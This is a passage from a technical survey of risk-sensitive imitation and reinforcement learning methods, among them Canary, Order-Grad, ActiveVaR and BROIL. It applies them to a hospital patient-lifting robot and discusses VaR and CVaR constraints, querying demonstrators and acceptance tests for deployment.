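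When the reward function is unknown, a moderate number of demonstrations would provably be enough, but the proof does not provide a practical algorithm. A hospital that has only recordings of a nurse therefore cannot use the method yet.

### Limiting the probability of a costly run

If engineers can write down the cost, they can constrain the VaR directly, without demonstrations. They set a limit $\ell$ and allow at most a $1-\alpha$ share of runs to exceed it. The obvious way to train with this constraint is to record whether each run exceeded the limit, but then nearly all runs give the same result. Replacing VaR with CVaR still leaves only the runs in the tail to learn from. Lacotte and colleagues call this lack of useful samples a main problem of training on tail risk. To avoid getting stuck, they trained RAIL and RS-GAIL as ordinary GAIL for the first 100 rounds.

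Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost instead, to which every run contributes. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of a large cost for any distribution with these two values:

$$P(C \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to $1-\alpha$ gives a sufficient condition for the VaR to be within the limit:

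$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} \;\le\; \ell$$

At the 0.95 level, the square root is 4.4, while the normal distribution would give 1.64. For policy B, the left-hand side is 27.8, compared with a CVaR of 25.8 and a VaR of 9. At the 0.98 level, the left-hand side is 38.6, although no run of B costs more than 30. The condition is safe because the bound behind it holds for every distribution, but it rejects many policies that would meet the real limit.

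The Canary algorithm must account for each step's effect on the variance, so the robot tracks the cost $y$ it has accumulated so far, as Lazzati and Metelli's policies track accumulated reward. A further cost $c$ raises the square of the total by $c^2 + 2yc$, so training can assign each step its share of the second moment.

Tangri and Calliess show that, under certain regularity assumptions, the relative variance of estimates from $N$ runs scales as $1/(pN)$ if training only records whether a run exceeded the limit, where $p$ is the probability that it does. For CVaR it scales as $1/((1-\alpha)N)$, and for Canary as $1/(fN)$, where $f$ is the share of runs with any cost at all. Canary's estimates therefore stay usable at strict levels if every run has some cost, but they lose this advantage if only falls have a cost.

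They compared Canary with other methods on three simulated tasks at the 0.98 level, with 30 training runs each. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot has to run fast without draining its battery. PointGoal involves reaching a target while avoiding hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with slippery tiles. The table shows how often the costs exceeded the limit in the second half of training, where 2% was allowed, and the reward in brackets:

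| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% (81) | 1.1% (4.0) | 1.6% (0.67) |
| Records only whether a run exceeds the limit | 3.0% (203) | 6.0% (12.1) | 4.1% (0.96) |
| CVaR constraint | 3.8% (123) | 1.5% (6.4) | 2.0% (0.93) |
| No constraint | 69% (1,321) | 51% (69) | 31% (1.0) |

Canary stayed within the limit in 82 of its 90 training runs, but this reduced its reward on EcoAnt. There it used a tenth of the permitted violations and earned 40% as much reward as the method that recorded only whether a run exceeded the limit. On PointGoal, Canary and the CVaR constraint both kept 87% of training runs within the limit, but the CVaR constraint earned more reward on average.

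Canary's guarantee does not explain its safety in these tests. At the 0.98 level, Cantelli's inequality requires the cost limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. Every training run on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended up violating this condition, with median distances of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations. These distances guarantee only that violations stay below 2.6% and 3.8%. Actual violations were rarer because the cost distributions were milder than the worst case the inequality allows. Tangri and Calliess also prove a bound on how badly an update can violate the constraints during training, but it grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, the value they used in the experiments.

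A normal distribution can greatly underestimate how often violations occur. With the mean and standard deviation observed on EcoAnt, it predicts about one violation in a billion runs, but the real rate was about two million times higher.

### Weighting runs by rank

Training can also aim at VaR or CVaR without approximating them by the mean and variance. *Order-Grad* (Parmas, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results of a small group of $k$ runs and gives each rank a weight. Putting all the weight on one rank approximates VaR, and spreading it equally over the worst few approximates CVaR. For each run in a larger batch, the method compares the average weighted result over all groups of $k$ that include the run with the average over all groups that do not. The difference replaces the usual reward signal in training. Computing these differences for 10,000 runs takes about a millisecond once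 the batch is sorted.

The resulting gradient is unbiased for the group of $k$ runs, but not for the true VaR or CVaR. For policy B, the expected highest cost among 20 runs is 20.7, and the expected average of the worst five among 100 is 24.1, while the true 0.95-CVaR is 25.8. In a one-dimensional test, Parmas and colleagues also found that larger groups reduced the bias but made the gradient noisier.

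For VaR, the bias can help training. Policy B's 0.95-VaR is 9 whether it drops 4% or 3% of patients, so training on the true VaR doesn't reward making drops rarer. But the expected 95th-lowest cost among 100 runs falls from 13.4 to 10.7 when the drop rate falls from 4% to 3%.

In their main experiments, Parmas and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems. In one, they rewarded correctness in the best two of four answers and penalised length only in the two longest. This removed extremely long answers with little loss of accuracy, whereas penalising the length of every answer in ordinary training made the answers collapse. A robot's designers could similarly penalise delay only in its slowest runs.

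### Different levels of caution on a real robot

For the four-legged robot described earlier, Zeng and Dixit maximised the mean reward subject to a limit on CVaR, which let the robot learn from good runs as well as bad ones. Methods that optimise CVaR alone give little weight to successful runs, and two such methods learned less from their successes in the same simulator. A simpler version of the CVaR constraint was unstable. Zeng and Dixit fixed this by capping the effect of extreme runs on each update and by estimating the rest of a run's reward instead of waiting for the run to end.

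They then tested policies trained at five CVaR levels, and one trained on the mean, in eight simulated environments that differed from the training environment. The policy trained at the 0.95 level had nearly twice the mean reward and twice the CVaR of the policy trained on the mean when speed measurements drifted or motor commands were delayed. The policy trained at a moderate level, 0.75, was best on slippery ground and with stale observations. The policy trained on the mean was best on a slope and with altered motor gains, the conditions closest to training.

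Training for caution can therefore raise the mean reward when conditions change but lower it when they do not. On flat ground, the real robot earned 1.05 units of reward per second with the 0.95 policy and 1.35 with the policy trained on the mean, and it never fell with either.

Letting the robot choose a policy as it walks avoids having to guess the conditions in advance, but the selection rule favors policies with variable rewards. It picks the policy with the highest average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, and the bonus is larger when the policy's rewards vary more. This is a sensible way to find the highest mean quickly, but a designer who cares about falls would rather subtract a penalty for variability. Zeng and Dixit suggest adding a measure of risk to the selection.

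### When the cost comes from a classifier

The methods differ in what they need to know and in how their inventors tested them:

| Method | Learns from demonstrations | Source of the cost | Main experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL | yes | classifier | five simulated tasks |
| RS-GAIL | yes | classifier | four simulated tasks with added noise |
| RS-BC and RS-KT | yes | known reward function | small random tasks in simulation |
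| Canary | no | written by engineers | three simulated tasks |
| Order-Grad | no | written by engineers | language models |
| Zeng and Dixit's method | no | written by engineers | simulation and a real four-legged robot |

A hospital that has only recordings can use RAIL or RS-GAIL. Both base a run's cost on a classifier that measures how much the run differs from the demonstrator's behavior, so a costly run isn't necessarily harmful. If a patient faints, catching him may require movements that appear in no recording, so the classifier gives the rescue a high cost. It gives a low cost to a lift that resembles the nurse's until the patient slips in the last second.

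The length of a run also affects its cost. With $c = \log D$, as in GAIL, every step has a negative cost, so each extra step lowers the total. Even when the classifier cannot distinguish the robot from the nurse and outputs 0.5 everywhere, an undiscounted lift of 100 steps has a cost of −69 and one of 60 steps has a cost of −42. The shortest runs then make up the high-cost tail. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, a fall ends the run early, so the shortest runs are also the worst, and penalizing the tail happens to discourage falls. On a ward, the shortest runs may be the quick, successful lifts, and RAIL would train the policy to make them rarer.

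The published results do not show these problems because the experiments scored the finished policies with the true cost function. Without that function, a falling CVaR during training shows only that the robot's worst runs look more like the nurse's.

Engineers can reduce this dependence by defining a cost for the outcomes that everyone agrees are bad and leaving the rest of the task to imitation. For example, a sensor can detect that the robot has dropped a patient, even if nobody can describe a good lift. But drops are rare, and Canary loses its advantage when the cost is zero in nearly every run. A cost based on the tilt of the patient's body or the load on the robot's grip would be better, since both vary in every lift and rise before a drop.

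## Reducing the risk of having misread the demonstrator's goal

A robot can have very few bad runs by its own cost function and still pursue the wrong goal. For example, it may misunderstand why a nurse pauses halfway through a lift and leave the pause out. Training it to avoid high-cost runs will not restore the pause, because its cost function does not penalize leaving it out.

Engineers can reduce this epistemic risk by asking the nurse for more information. They can also hedge by choosing a policy that does tolerably well under every goal that is still likely given her demonstrations. Both methods start from reward functions sampled by Bayesian IRL.

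### Asking where the policy might lose most

More demonstrations of the same kind may add little, so it helps if the robot can choose the situation it asks about. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm for this called ActiveVaR. It computes the policy loss separately for each state $s$:

$$L(s,R) = V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi_{\text{MAP}}}_R(s)$$

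Here $V_R(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards, and $\pi_{\text{MAP}}$ is the best policy for the single most probable reward function. The algorithm repeats a short loop:

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and find $\pi_{\text{MAP}}$.
2. For each state, compute the loss under every sampled reward function and take the $\alpha$-VaR.
3. Stop if the highest of these VaRs is below a threshold $\varepsilon$.
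4. Otherwise, ask the demonstrator what she would do in the state with the highest VaR, add her answer to the demonstrations and return to step 1.

In the red-cell example, the detour costs 3. Crossing the cell costs 1 in three of the ten samples, 2 in five, 4 in one, and 11 in one. The most probable cost is 2, so $\pi_{\text{MAP}}$ crosses the cell, with a 0.95-VaR of 8. If the threshold is 2.5, the robot asks.

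Suppose the demonstrator follows the softmax model with $c=1$. If she crosses the cell, a cost of 11 becomes so improbable that the VaR falls to 0, and one question is enough. If she takes the detour, the probabilities of the four costs become 10%, 39%, 21% and 29%. A cost of 2 is still the most probable, so the robot still plans to cross and the VaR stays at 8. If she takes the detour again when asked a second time, the probability of a cost of 11 rises to 52%, the robot switches to the detour and the VaR falls to 1. This calculation treats the second answer as independent evidence, although a person asked the same question twice may repeat her first answer.

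With an older method, Active Sampling, the robot asks wherever it is least sure which action the demonstrator would take, which can waste questions. Brown and colleagues compared this method with ActiveVaR in a small grid world, starting each with one demonstration. With both methods, the robot first asked about the same corner. With Active Sampling, it then asked about another cell beside the blue terrain. But a robot that starts on that side of the grid has to cross blue terrain anyway, so knowing how bad blue is would not change its route much. With ActiveVaR, the robot asked about yellow terrain instead.

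On grids of 8 by 8 cells with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy loss faster than Active Sampling. Its lead over randomly chosen questions was small in one version of the experiment, where every cell had many features and nearly any question was informative. The lead was much larger with sparse features, or when the experimenters looked at the worst starting state instead of the average. Choosing questions at random then took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

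The demonstrator can also criticise instead of demonstrating. With ActiveVaR, the robot shows her a run that starts in the state with the highest VaR, and she marks which parts are good and which are bad. Another method, ARC, chooses the run expected to give the most information about the reward function. ARC reduced the loss more per question than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, compared with 0.01 seconds. Brown and colleagues call this a difference of three orders of magnitude, but their timings differ by a factor of about 86,000. The timings probably exclude the sampling of reward functions, because choosing a question at random took 0.0015 seconds, which is too short to solve thousands of planning problems. A nurse won't wait 14 minutes between questions. If she can answer only one question a day, however, the computer can choose it overnight, and ARC may be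 the better method.

The other two experiments were closer to real tasks. In one, Brown and colleagues used a keyboard to steer a simulated car through three lanes of traffic. As they supplied more demonstrations, ActiveVaR's questions shifted to rarer situations that the driving had not covered. The simulator had no true reward function, so the experiment does not measure how much the answers would have helped.

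In the third experiment, a robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a crowded table. For each question, it generated 50 arrangements and picked the one with the highest 0.95-VaR. It measured the loss as the distance between its chosen spot and the best spot under each sampled reward function. Over 100 trials with artificial demonstrators, these questions led to smaller errors than random questions did, and the VaR bound stayed above the actual worst error. A threshold in centimetres is much easier to set than one in units of reward. But distance can misstate the harm, since a spoon two centimetres from the ideal spot may be in the bowl or beside it.

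ActiveVaR keeps asking questions while even one state has a high VaR, so its stopping rule is usually stricter than a limit on the average policy loss. But the rule can fail when unlikely losses are spread across many states, which is also why VaR is a poor measure of a robot certified in parts. Suppose a robot works equally often in ten rooms and ignores a different feature in each. For each room, there is an independent 4% chance that the nurse cares about the ignored feature, in which case the loss there is 10. The 0.95-VaR is 0 in every room, so the robot asks nothing, even though the 0.95-VaR of the loss averaged over the rooms is 2.

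### When the robot has seen enough

The engineers need a scale to choose the threshold $\varepsilon$. Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the loss by the return of the best policy, so that a threshold of 5% means a return within 5% of the best. This works only if returns are positive. In a task where every reward is a penalty, the best return is negative, so the loss divided by it is never positive, and the robot stops at once.

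Trinh and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the loss of a random policy instead. After every demonstration, the robot updates the posterior and computes the VaR of this normalised loss. It declares that it has seen enough when the VaR is at most $\varepsilon$. A second rule suits a hospital that already has a factory policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ and wants to know whether the learned one is better:

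$$\frac{V_R^{\pi} - V_R^{\pi_{\text{base}}}}{V_R^{\pi_{\text{base}}}}$$

The robot stops when a high-confidence lower bound on this relative improvement exceeds a chosen percentage. If the factory policy has a negative return, the formula gives improvements a negative sign, so the engineers would have to divide by the absolute value of that return.

Checking the result after each test run and stopping at the first success makes false approvals more common. Repeated checks are less of a problem with demonstrations. If the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right, the posterior probability that the loss is within the limit is at least $\alpha$ whenever the robot stops, apart from sampling error. If either is wrong, every check is another chance to stop too early.

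Trinh and colleagues compared the VaR rule, which uses the normalised loss, with two rules of thumb in a grid world, a driving game, a lunar lander and a task in which a robot has to reach a goal without touching lava. One rule of thumb stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy reproduces a set of demonstrations held out from training. They scored each rule by how well its decisions to stop matched the true loss, where 1 is perfect. In the grid world and the driving game, the VaR rule scored close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Stopping when the policy no longer changed took slightly fewer still in those two tasks, but it was much less accurate, because a policy can also stop changing when the demonstrations are repetitive.

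In the test with suboptimal demonstrations, false approvals stayed below 5% when up to about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and the VaR rule's overall accuracy stayed above 95% when up to about 30% were. However, in simulations of the grid world and the driving game, the rule required the artificial demonstrator to show the right action in about two-thirds of all states. Choosing the states with ActiveVaR's criterion reduced that number by 13%.

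The 11 people in the user study had to show far fewer. They used a threshold of 0.3 and rated the finished policy from 1 to 5 without knowing which rule had ended the lesson:

| Stopping rule | Share of states shown, grid world | Rating | Share of states shown, driving | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR of normalised loss | 22% | 4.3 | 25% | 4.2 |
| Policy stops changing | 45% | 3.5 | 69% | 3.0 |
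| Matches held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.0 |

The differences in the number of states were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people needed fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrator because they chose informative states, while it chose states at random. If so, a nurse may be able to teach the robot quickly without an algorithm that picks the questions.

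### Why it is hard to minimise VaR

Some uncertainty about the goal will remain after the questions stop, so the engineers can look for a policy that is robust to it. Brown and Niekum tried this with hill climbing. They started with the policy that was best for the most likely reward function. At each step, they considered every change of action in a single state and made the one that most reduced the 0.99-VaR of the policy loss. They stopped when no change reduced it further.

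In a test of the method on a grid of white and red cells, a single demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. From a second starting point, the initial policy crossed red cells, while the improved policy went around them.

Hill climbing can get stuck. A route round a red patch may require new actions in several cells, and the first change on its own may send the robot in circles. Even without this difficulty, VaR itself can be a trap. In the red-cell example, let the robot cross with probability $q$ and take the detour otherwise. For each goal, its policy loss is then the weighted average of the losses of the two routes. The level of 0.7 is lower than anyone would use, but it keeps the arithmetic short:

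| Probability $q$ of crossing | 0 | 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7-VaR of policy loss | 1 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |

A search that starts from the detour and accepts only small improvements stops at 0.89, although 0 is available at the other end.

VaR at this level allows the robot to ignore goals with a total probability of 30%. At $q=1/9$ it ignores the possibility that the cell costs 1, and at $q=1$ it ignores the possibilities that the cell costs 4 or 11. Finding the best policy is easy once the set of ignored goals is fixed, but finding the right set is hard. With 2,000 equally likely sampled goals and a level of 0.95, there are about $10^{171}$ ways to choose the 100 goals to ignore.

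Delage and Mannor proved in 2010 that optimising VaR over policies is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a power of its size, and most computer scientists think none exists. CVaR avoids this difficulty because it is convex in the mixture of policies, so a search that can't find a small improvement has found the best policy.

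### BROIL, a linear program for hedging

BROIL, or Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, is the method that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2020 for finding such a policy. It searches over occupancy measures instead of policies, because the mean cost is linear in the occupancy measure $\rho$. Let $c_i$ be the cost function of the $i$-th sampled goal and $p_i$ its probability. The loss under that goal is

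$$L_i(\rho) = \sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,\rho(s,a) - b_i$$

where $b_i$ is a fixed reference. If $b_i=0$, the loss is the policy's own cost. If $b_i$ is the demonstrator's cost under goal $i$, it is the regret against her. The cost of the best policy for that goal would make it the policy loss.

Not every list of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to each state $s'$ have to add up:

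$$\sum_{a} \rho(s',a) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{s}\sum_{a} \rho(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a) \;=\; p_0(s')$$

The first term is how often the robot acts in $s'$, and the second is how often it arrives there from an earlier step, with later visits discounted in both. What remains must be the probability that it starts there, $p_0(s')$.

The minimisation formula for CVaR supplies the rest. The variable $z_i$ stands for the amount by which the loss under goal $i$ exceeds the threshold $\nu$:

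$$\min_{\rho,\nu,z}\;\; \lambda\sum_i p_i L_i(\rho) + (1-\lambda)\Big(\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i \ge L_i(\rho)-\nu,\;\; z_i \ge 0,\;\; \rho \ge 0$$

together with the equation for the visits. Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the mean, whereas in RAIL it was the weight on CVaR. The objective and all the constraints are linear, so standard software finds the optimum. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ then gives the policy.

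Brown and colleagues write the program in terms of returns, which reverses the signs. The program in their main text is correct, but the one in their appendix has the wrong sign on the $z$ term. With that sign, increasing $z$ always improves the objective, so the program has no finite solution. Solving the correct version with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

For the red cell, with the policy loss as $L_i$, the results are:

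| Policy | Expected loss | 0.9-CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 0.9 | 8 |
| Always take the detour | 1.1 | 2 |
| Cross with probability 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.6 |

If the robot has to commit to one route, crossing is better than the detour only when the weight $\lambda$ on the mean exceeds about 0.97. If it may choose at random, crossing with probability 0.2 has a lower CVaR than either route alone, because the two routes do badly under different goals. This mixture loses 1.6 on average if the cell costs either 1 or 11, and less if the cost is in between. It is the best choice for every $\lambda$ up to about 0.976. For higher values the robot should always cross, so always taking the detour is never optimal.

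### Absolute cost or regret

The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of $\lambda$. With all the weight on the 0.9-CVaR and the same ten samples, the robot's behaviour at the red cell depends on what it compares itself with:

| Compared with | Best probability of crossing |
|---|---|
| Nothing (absolute cost) | 0 |
| The best policy for each goal | 0.2 |
| A demonstrator who takes the detour | 0 |
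| A demonstrator who crosses | 1 |

The absolute objective favours options with a known cost, such as the detour, which always costs 3. The regret objective favours the demonstrator's behaviour, because copying her exactly gives a regret of zero under every goal. A robot that minimises the CVaR of its regret departs from her behaviour only if doing so does not worsen the result under the worst of the likely goals. RS-GAIL also measures the robot against the demonstrator, but it compares how runs vary by chance, while BROIL compares average performance under each possible goal.

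In the earlier grid experiment, the absolute objective took a short cut through one red cell, while the regret objective avoided red altogether. Those results used 2,000 sampled reward functions and a level of 0.95. Brown and colleagues also varied $\lambda$. As the weight on the mean rose, the regret objective increasingly favored the short cut, and with all the weight on the mean, both objectives led through red cells. In one of the demonstrated cells, the absolute objective's policy departed from the demonstrator's action because the softmax parameter was low enough that some of her actions counted as possible mistakes. With a higher value, the policy copied all of them.

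A cautious policy may therefore not follow the nurse everywhere she has shown what to do. If the hospital trusts her procedure, the regret objective is the more natural choice. But if she made her recordings under time pressure, that objective would build in her shortcuts, because it uses her performance as the standard. The absolute objective avoids that standard but still depends on the reward functions inferred from her recordings.

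The other BROIL experiment had no demonstrations. A factory with many machines has to decide when to replace their parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its unknown cost has a longer tail as a machine ages. The factory never replaces anything when all the weight is on the mean. With all the weight on the 0.99-CVaR, it always replaces the parts of the oldest machines and sometimes those of machines in the middle two age groups. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ improved CVaR greatly while reducing expected return only a little.

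### Random choices on a physical robot

Replacing parts at random is no problem in a factory with hundreds of machines. If the policy says to replace parts with a probability of 30%, the manager replaces them in 30% of the machines. The total cost is then close to the average, which BROIL hedges.

A patient experiences only one run. In the red-cell example, if the cell's penalty is 11, a robot that crosses with probability 0.2 loses 8 in one run out of five and nothing in the others, so no run has the average loss of 1.6. To measure the risk of a single run, one can draw a goal from the posterior and a route from the policy, then record the loss. The 0.9-CVaR of this loss is 3.2 for the mixed policy and 2 for the detour. Measured this way, every increase in the probability of crossing raises the CVaR.

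Randomising is therefore reasonable when the same owner bears the losses from many runs and can absorb the worst of them. It is hard to justify when each run affects a different person, because it lowers the average harm by exposing some people to all of it. Randomising also prevents the nurses who work beside the robot from learning to anticipate its movements, and it makes testing take longer, since only about 10 of 50 test runs would take the short route.

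The engineers can forbid random choices, but the program then contains a yes-or-no decision for every action in every state, which generally makes it much harder to solve. In a small task, they can instead solve the linear program, round each choice to the most probable action and recompute the CVaR. For the red cell, rounding selects the detour. This makes the robot predictable and raises the CVaR of the policy loss modestly, from 1.6 to 2.

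### Continuous control

The linear program needs a list of all states and the probability of every transition, which nobody has for a robot arm. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace it with trial and error. Their algorithm, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy and scores every run under each sampled reward function. It averages the scores, finds the threshold $\nu$ by trying each of the averages, and then adjusts the policy. In terms of losses, goal $i$ has the following weight in the adjustment:

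$$p_i\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[L_i \ge \nu]\Big)$$

With $\alpha=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.8$, an ordinary goal has a weight of $0.8\,p_i$ and a goal in the tail has a weight of $4.8\,p_i$. RAIL puts extra weight on the robot's worst runs, whereas PG-BROIL puts it on the goals under which the robot does worst on average. Adding candidate goals takes more computation but no more trial runs.

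The formula can give the tail too much weight when there are only a few candidates. If the robot takes the detour round the red cell, the loss is highest when the cell has a penalty of 1, which has a probability of 30%. The worst tenth should include only a third of that probability, but the formula counts all of it, giving the tail three times the weight it should have. The error is negligible with thousands of equally likely samples, but two of the experiments by Javed and colleagues used only five and seven candidates.

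In the experiment with five candidates, a simulated robot had to reach a goal past a grey region. Entering the region had an average value of +5 but a 5% chance of a penalty of 500. When $\lambda$ put most of the weight on the mean, the robot drove straight through. As $\lambda$ fell, it avoided more of the region. At $\lambda=0$, training became unstable, and the policy had a worse mean and CVaR than the one for $\lambda=0.2$. Javed and colleagues suspect that the abrupt cut-off between tail and non-tail goals was responsible, but a smooth risk measure gave similar results.

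They also tested PG-BROIL on goals inferred from comparisons between demonstrations, using Bayesian REX to sample the reward functions. In TrashBot, a robot has to collect rubbish in a white area without entering the grey border. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target, and a region that no demonstration entered may lie in the way. The table gives average counts per run:

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps on target | Steps in unknown region |
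|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Single best reward function | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward function | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

In TrashBot, hedging more than doubled the amount of rubbish the robot collected, so it did not trade performance for safety. The three comparisons did not show whether being on white ground was good in itself. The single best reward function gave it a positive weight, so the robot could earn reward by staying there and doing nothing. Many of the sampled functions gave it a negative weight, so a policy that also had to do well under those functions could not rely on white ground and collected rubbish instead.

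On Reacher, the demonstrations contained no information about the unknown region, so its weight ranged from −1 to 1 across the samples. The mean happened to be positive, which was enough to send the arm into the region. GAIL and RAIL mostly stayed out of the region but rarely reached the target. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9, while the best competing method scored 1.7.

These results make PG-BROIL look slightly better than it is. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best of several values of $\lambda$, which they could identify only because they knew the true goal. Cloning, GAIL and RAIL were also given only the better demonstration from each compared pair, so they had just three in TrashBot. On Reacher, the difference between 102.0 and 94.5 steps on target is small compared with a standard deviation of 60 or more.

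All these experiments used a handful of hand-chosen features. Javed and colleagues deferred learning from camera images to future work. Bajgar and colleagues present their neural method as a step towards Bayesian IRL in higher-dimensional settings, and it might supply the samples that PG-BROIL would need. In August 2026, however, they still described robust policies and active questions as further work that their method makes possible.

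### Whether to ask or to hedge

In the red-cell example, the lowest expected loss without further information is 0.9 per run, from always crossing. If the robot first asks the demonstrator which route she would take, and then picks the route with the lower expected loss given her answer, the expected loss falls to 0.23. Over 1,000 runs, a single answer therefore reduces the total expected loss by about 670. Hedging by crossing with probability 0.2 instead raises the expected loss to 1.06, which is 0.16 more than always crossing, and the robot incurs this extra loss in every run for as long as it remains uncertain.

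A robot that will repeat a task many times should first ask what the demonstrator wanted, if somebody can answer. But a robot that meets an unfamiliar patch of floor while carrying a patient can't wait for an answer, so it has to hedge across the goals the demonstrator might have had.

The states with the highest VaR are often too dangerous to recreate for a demonstrator. A hospital would not put a patient half out of the robot's grip to see what the nurse does, for example, but she could watch a simulated run and mark the moment it goes wrong. Brown and colleagues note that such criticism may also come more naturally to people than choosing an action out of context.

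The two remedies work better together. ActiveVaR evaluates the policy that is best for the most probable goal. In the red-cell example, that policy crosses the cell and has a VaR of 8. The detour has a VaR of 2, so a robot that evaluated the detour instead would meet the threshold of 2.5 without asking the demonstrator anything. This would save her time, but the robot would keep taking a route that is probably wrong. If she is available, the engineers can ask her questions until further answers no longer change the policy much, and hedge against the remaining uncertainty about her goal.

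### A goal outside the candidate set

Neither remedy protects the robot if the true goal is not among the candidates. If the red cell's true penalty is 100, the mixed policy, which was designed for penalties of up to 11, loses 19.4 per run on average, twelve times its 0.9-CVaR. Always taking the detour looked worse, but it loses nothing in this case.

If a reward feature is missing, the robot may not query the demonstrator about the right situations. In the earlier example, a robot moves patients from bed to chair in a ward where the chair is on the left in two of the 50 rooms. If its reward features describe only the position relative to the bed, every candidate goal that fits the recordings has it put the patient down on the right. The candidates agree about the two unusual rooms, so the policy loss there is zero under all of them. ActiveVaR will therefore never query those rooms, the test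 of Trinh and colleagues will indicate that the robot has enough demonstrations, and BROIL will have no disagreement to hedge against. Trinh and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features.

Even if the nurse demonstrates the task in one of these rooms, the model can't represent the reason for her action. It has to treat the action as a mistake or infer that she cares little where the patient ends up, and the second inference makes every policy look safer. The engineers should therefore choose the rooms for some questions at random instead of letting the algorithm choose them. Fifty such questions have an 87% chance of including a room with the chair on the left. An answer that is improbable under every sampled goal suggests that the model is missing a feature.

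## Deciding whether to deploy and checking the estimate in use

The hospital now has a trained policy, a record of test lifts and a sample of the goals the nurse might have had. It still has to decide whether the robot may lift patients, and it needs a way to find out later if the decision was wrong.

### An acceptance rule

Before testing starts, the hospital fixes a level and a limit for the trajectory cost $C$, and another level and limit for the policy loss $L$. It deploys the robot only if

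$$\overline{\mathrm{VaR}}_{\alpha_1}(C) \le \ell_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \overline{\mathrm{VaR}}_{\alpha_2}(L) \le \ell_2$$

where the bar stands for a 95% upper confidence bound.

Using the bound instead of the point estimate makes a robot whose VaR is too high much less likely to pass. Suppose the robot exceeds the cost limit in 6% of lifts, so that its true 0.95-VaR is above the limit. In a test of 100 lifts, the point estimate is the 95th-lowest cost, which is still within the limit 44% of the time. The order-statistic bound is the 99th-lowest cost, which is within the limit only 1.5% of the time. However, good robots sometimes fail too. A robot that exceeds the limit in just 1% of lifts would fail this test 26% of the time. With 200 lifts that falls to about 5%, so the remedy is a longer test rather than a repeat of the short one.

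Each limit has to hold separately because a policy can have a low risk on one measure and a high risk on the other. In the earlier driving example, the car that kept right had a 0.95-VaR of 0 for trajectory cost and 7.4 for policy loss, while the car that moved over had 10 and 0.6. If the limits are 5 for trajectory cost and 1 for policy loss, the first car fails on policy loss and the second on trajectory cost. Requiring both tests cannot make a wrong approval more likely, since a robot that exceeds one limit still has to pass the test for that limit.

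The bound on the policy loss accounts only for sampling error, so it would be prudent to repeat the calculation with other plausible priors and with a model that assumes the nurse is less reliable, and to require the limit to hold each time.

Neither limit restricts the costs beyond the quantile, so the hospital should report how many test lifts exceeded the limit, the highest cost, the CVaR, and the cap on costs used to compute the CVaR's confidence bound.

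### Where the limit comes from

The nurse's record is the easiest limit to defend, because patients already accept her level of risk. But her VaR is also an estimate. If she and the robot each perform 50 lifts and VaR is taken at the 0.9 level, a cautious comparison requires the robot's upper bound, its 49th-lowest cost, to be no higher than the nurse's lower bound, her 41st-lowest. A robot exactly as good as the nurse would pass about one time in 250. More lifts don't solve this, because a test meant to show that the robot is no worse will nearly always fail a robot that is only equal. The hospital has to allow the robot a margin, such as 10% above her VaR, and set it in advance.

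The hospital can also base a limit on harm to patients. If doctors know the load at which spinal injuries begin, the limit can be the cost of a lift with that load, and every run above it could injure a patient. A nurse's careless demonstrations do not raise this limit. The policy loss has no physical unit, so the hospital could show nurses simulated runs of policies with different losses and note the lowest loss at which they would refuse to allow the policy on the ward.

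A regulator could set the same VaR limit for all manufacturers, which would stop them from choosing their own after seeing their results. It would also have to prescribe the cost scale and the test conditions, since a manufacturer could otherwise lower the VaR by rescaling the costs or testing with light dummies.

### From a level to a number of events

A level of 0.99 sounds strict, but a fleet that makes 5,000 runs a day and exactly meets its limit at that level exceeds it about 50 times a day. If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all stay within the limit is $\alpha^n$:

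| Level | Expected exceedances per day | Chance of a day without any |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.99999 | 0.05 | 95% |

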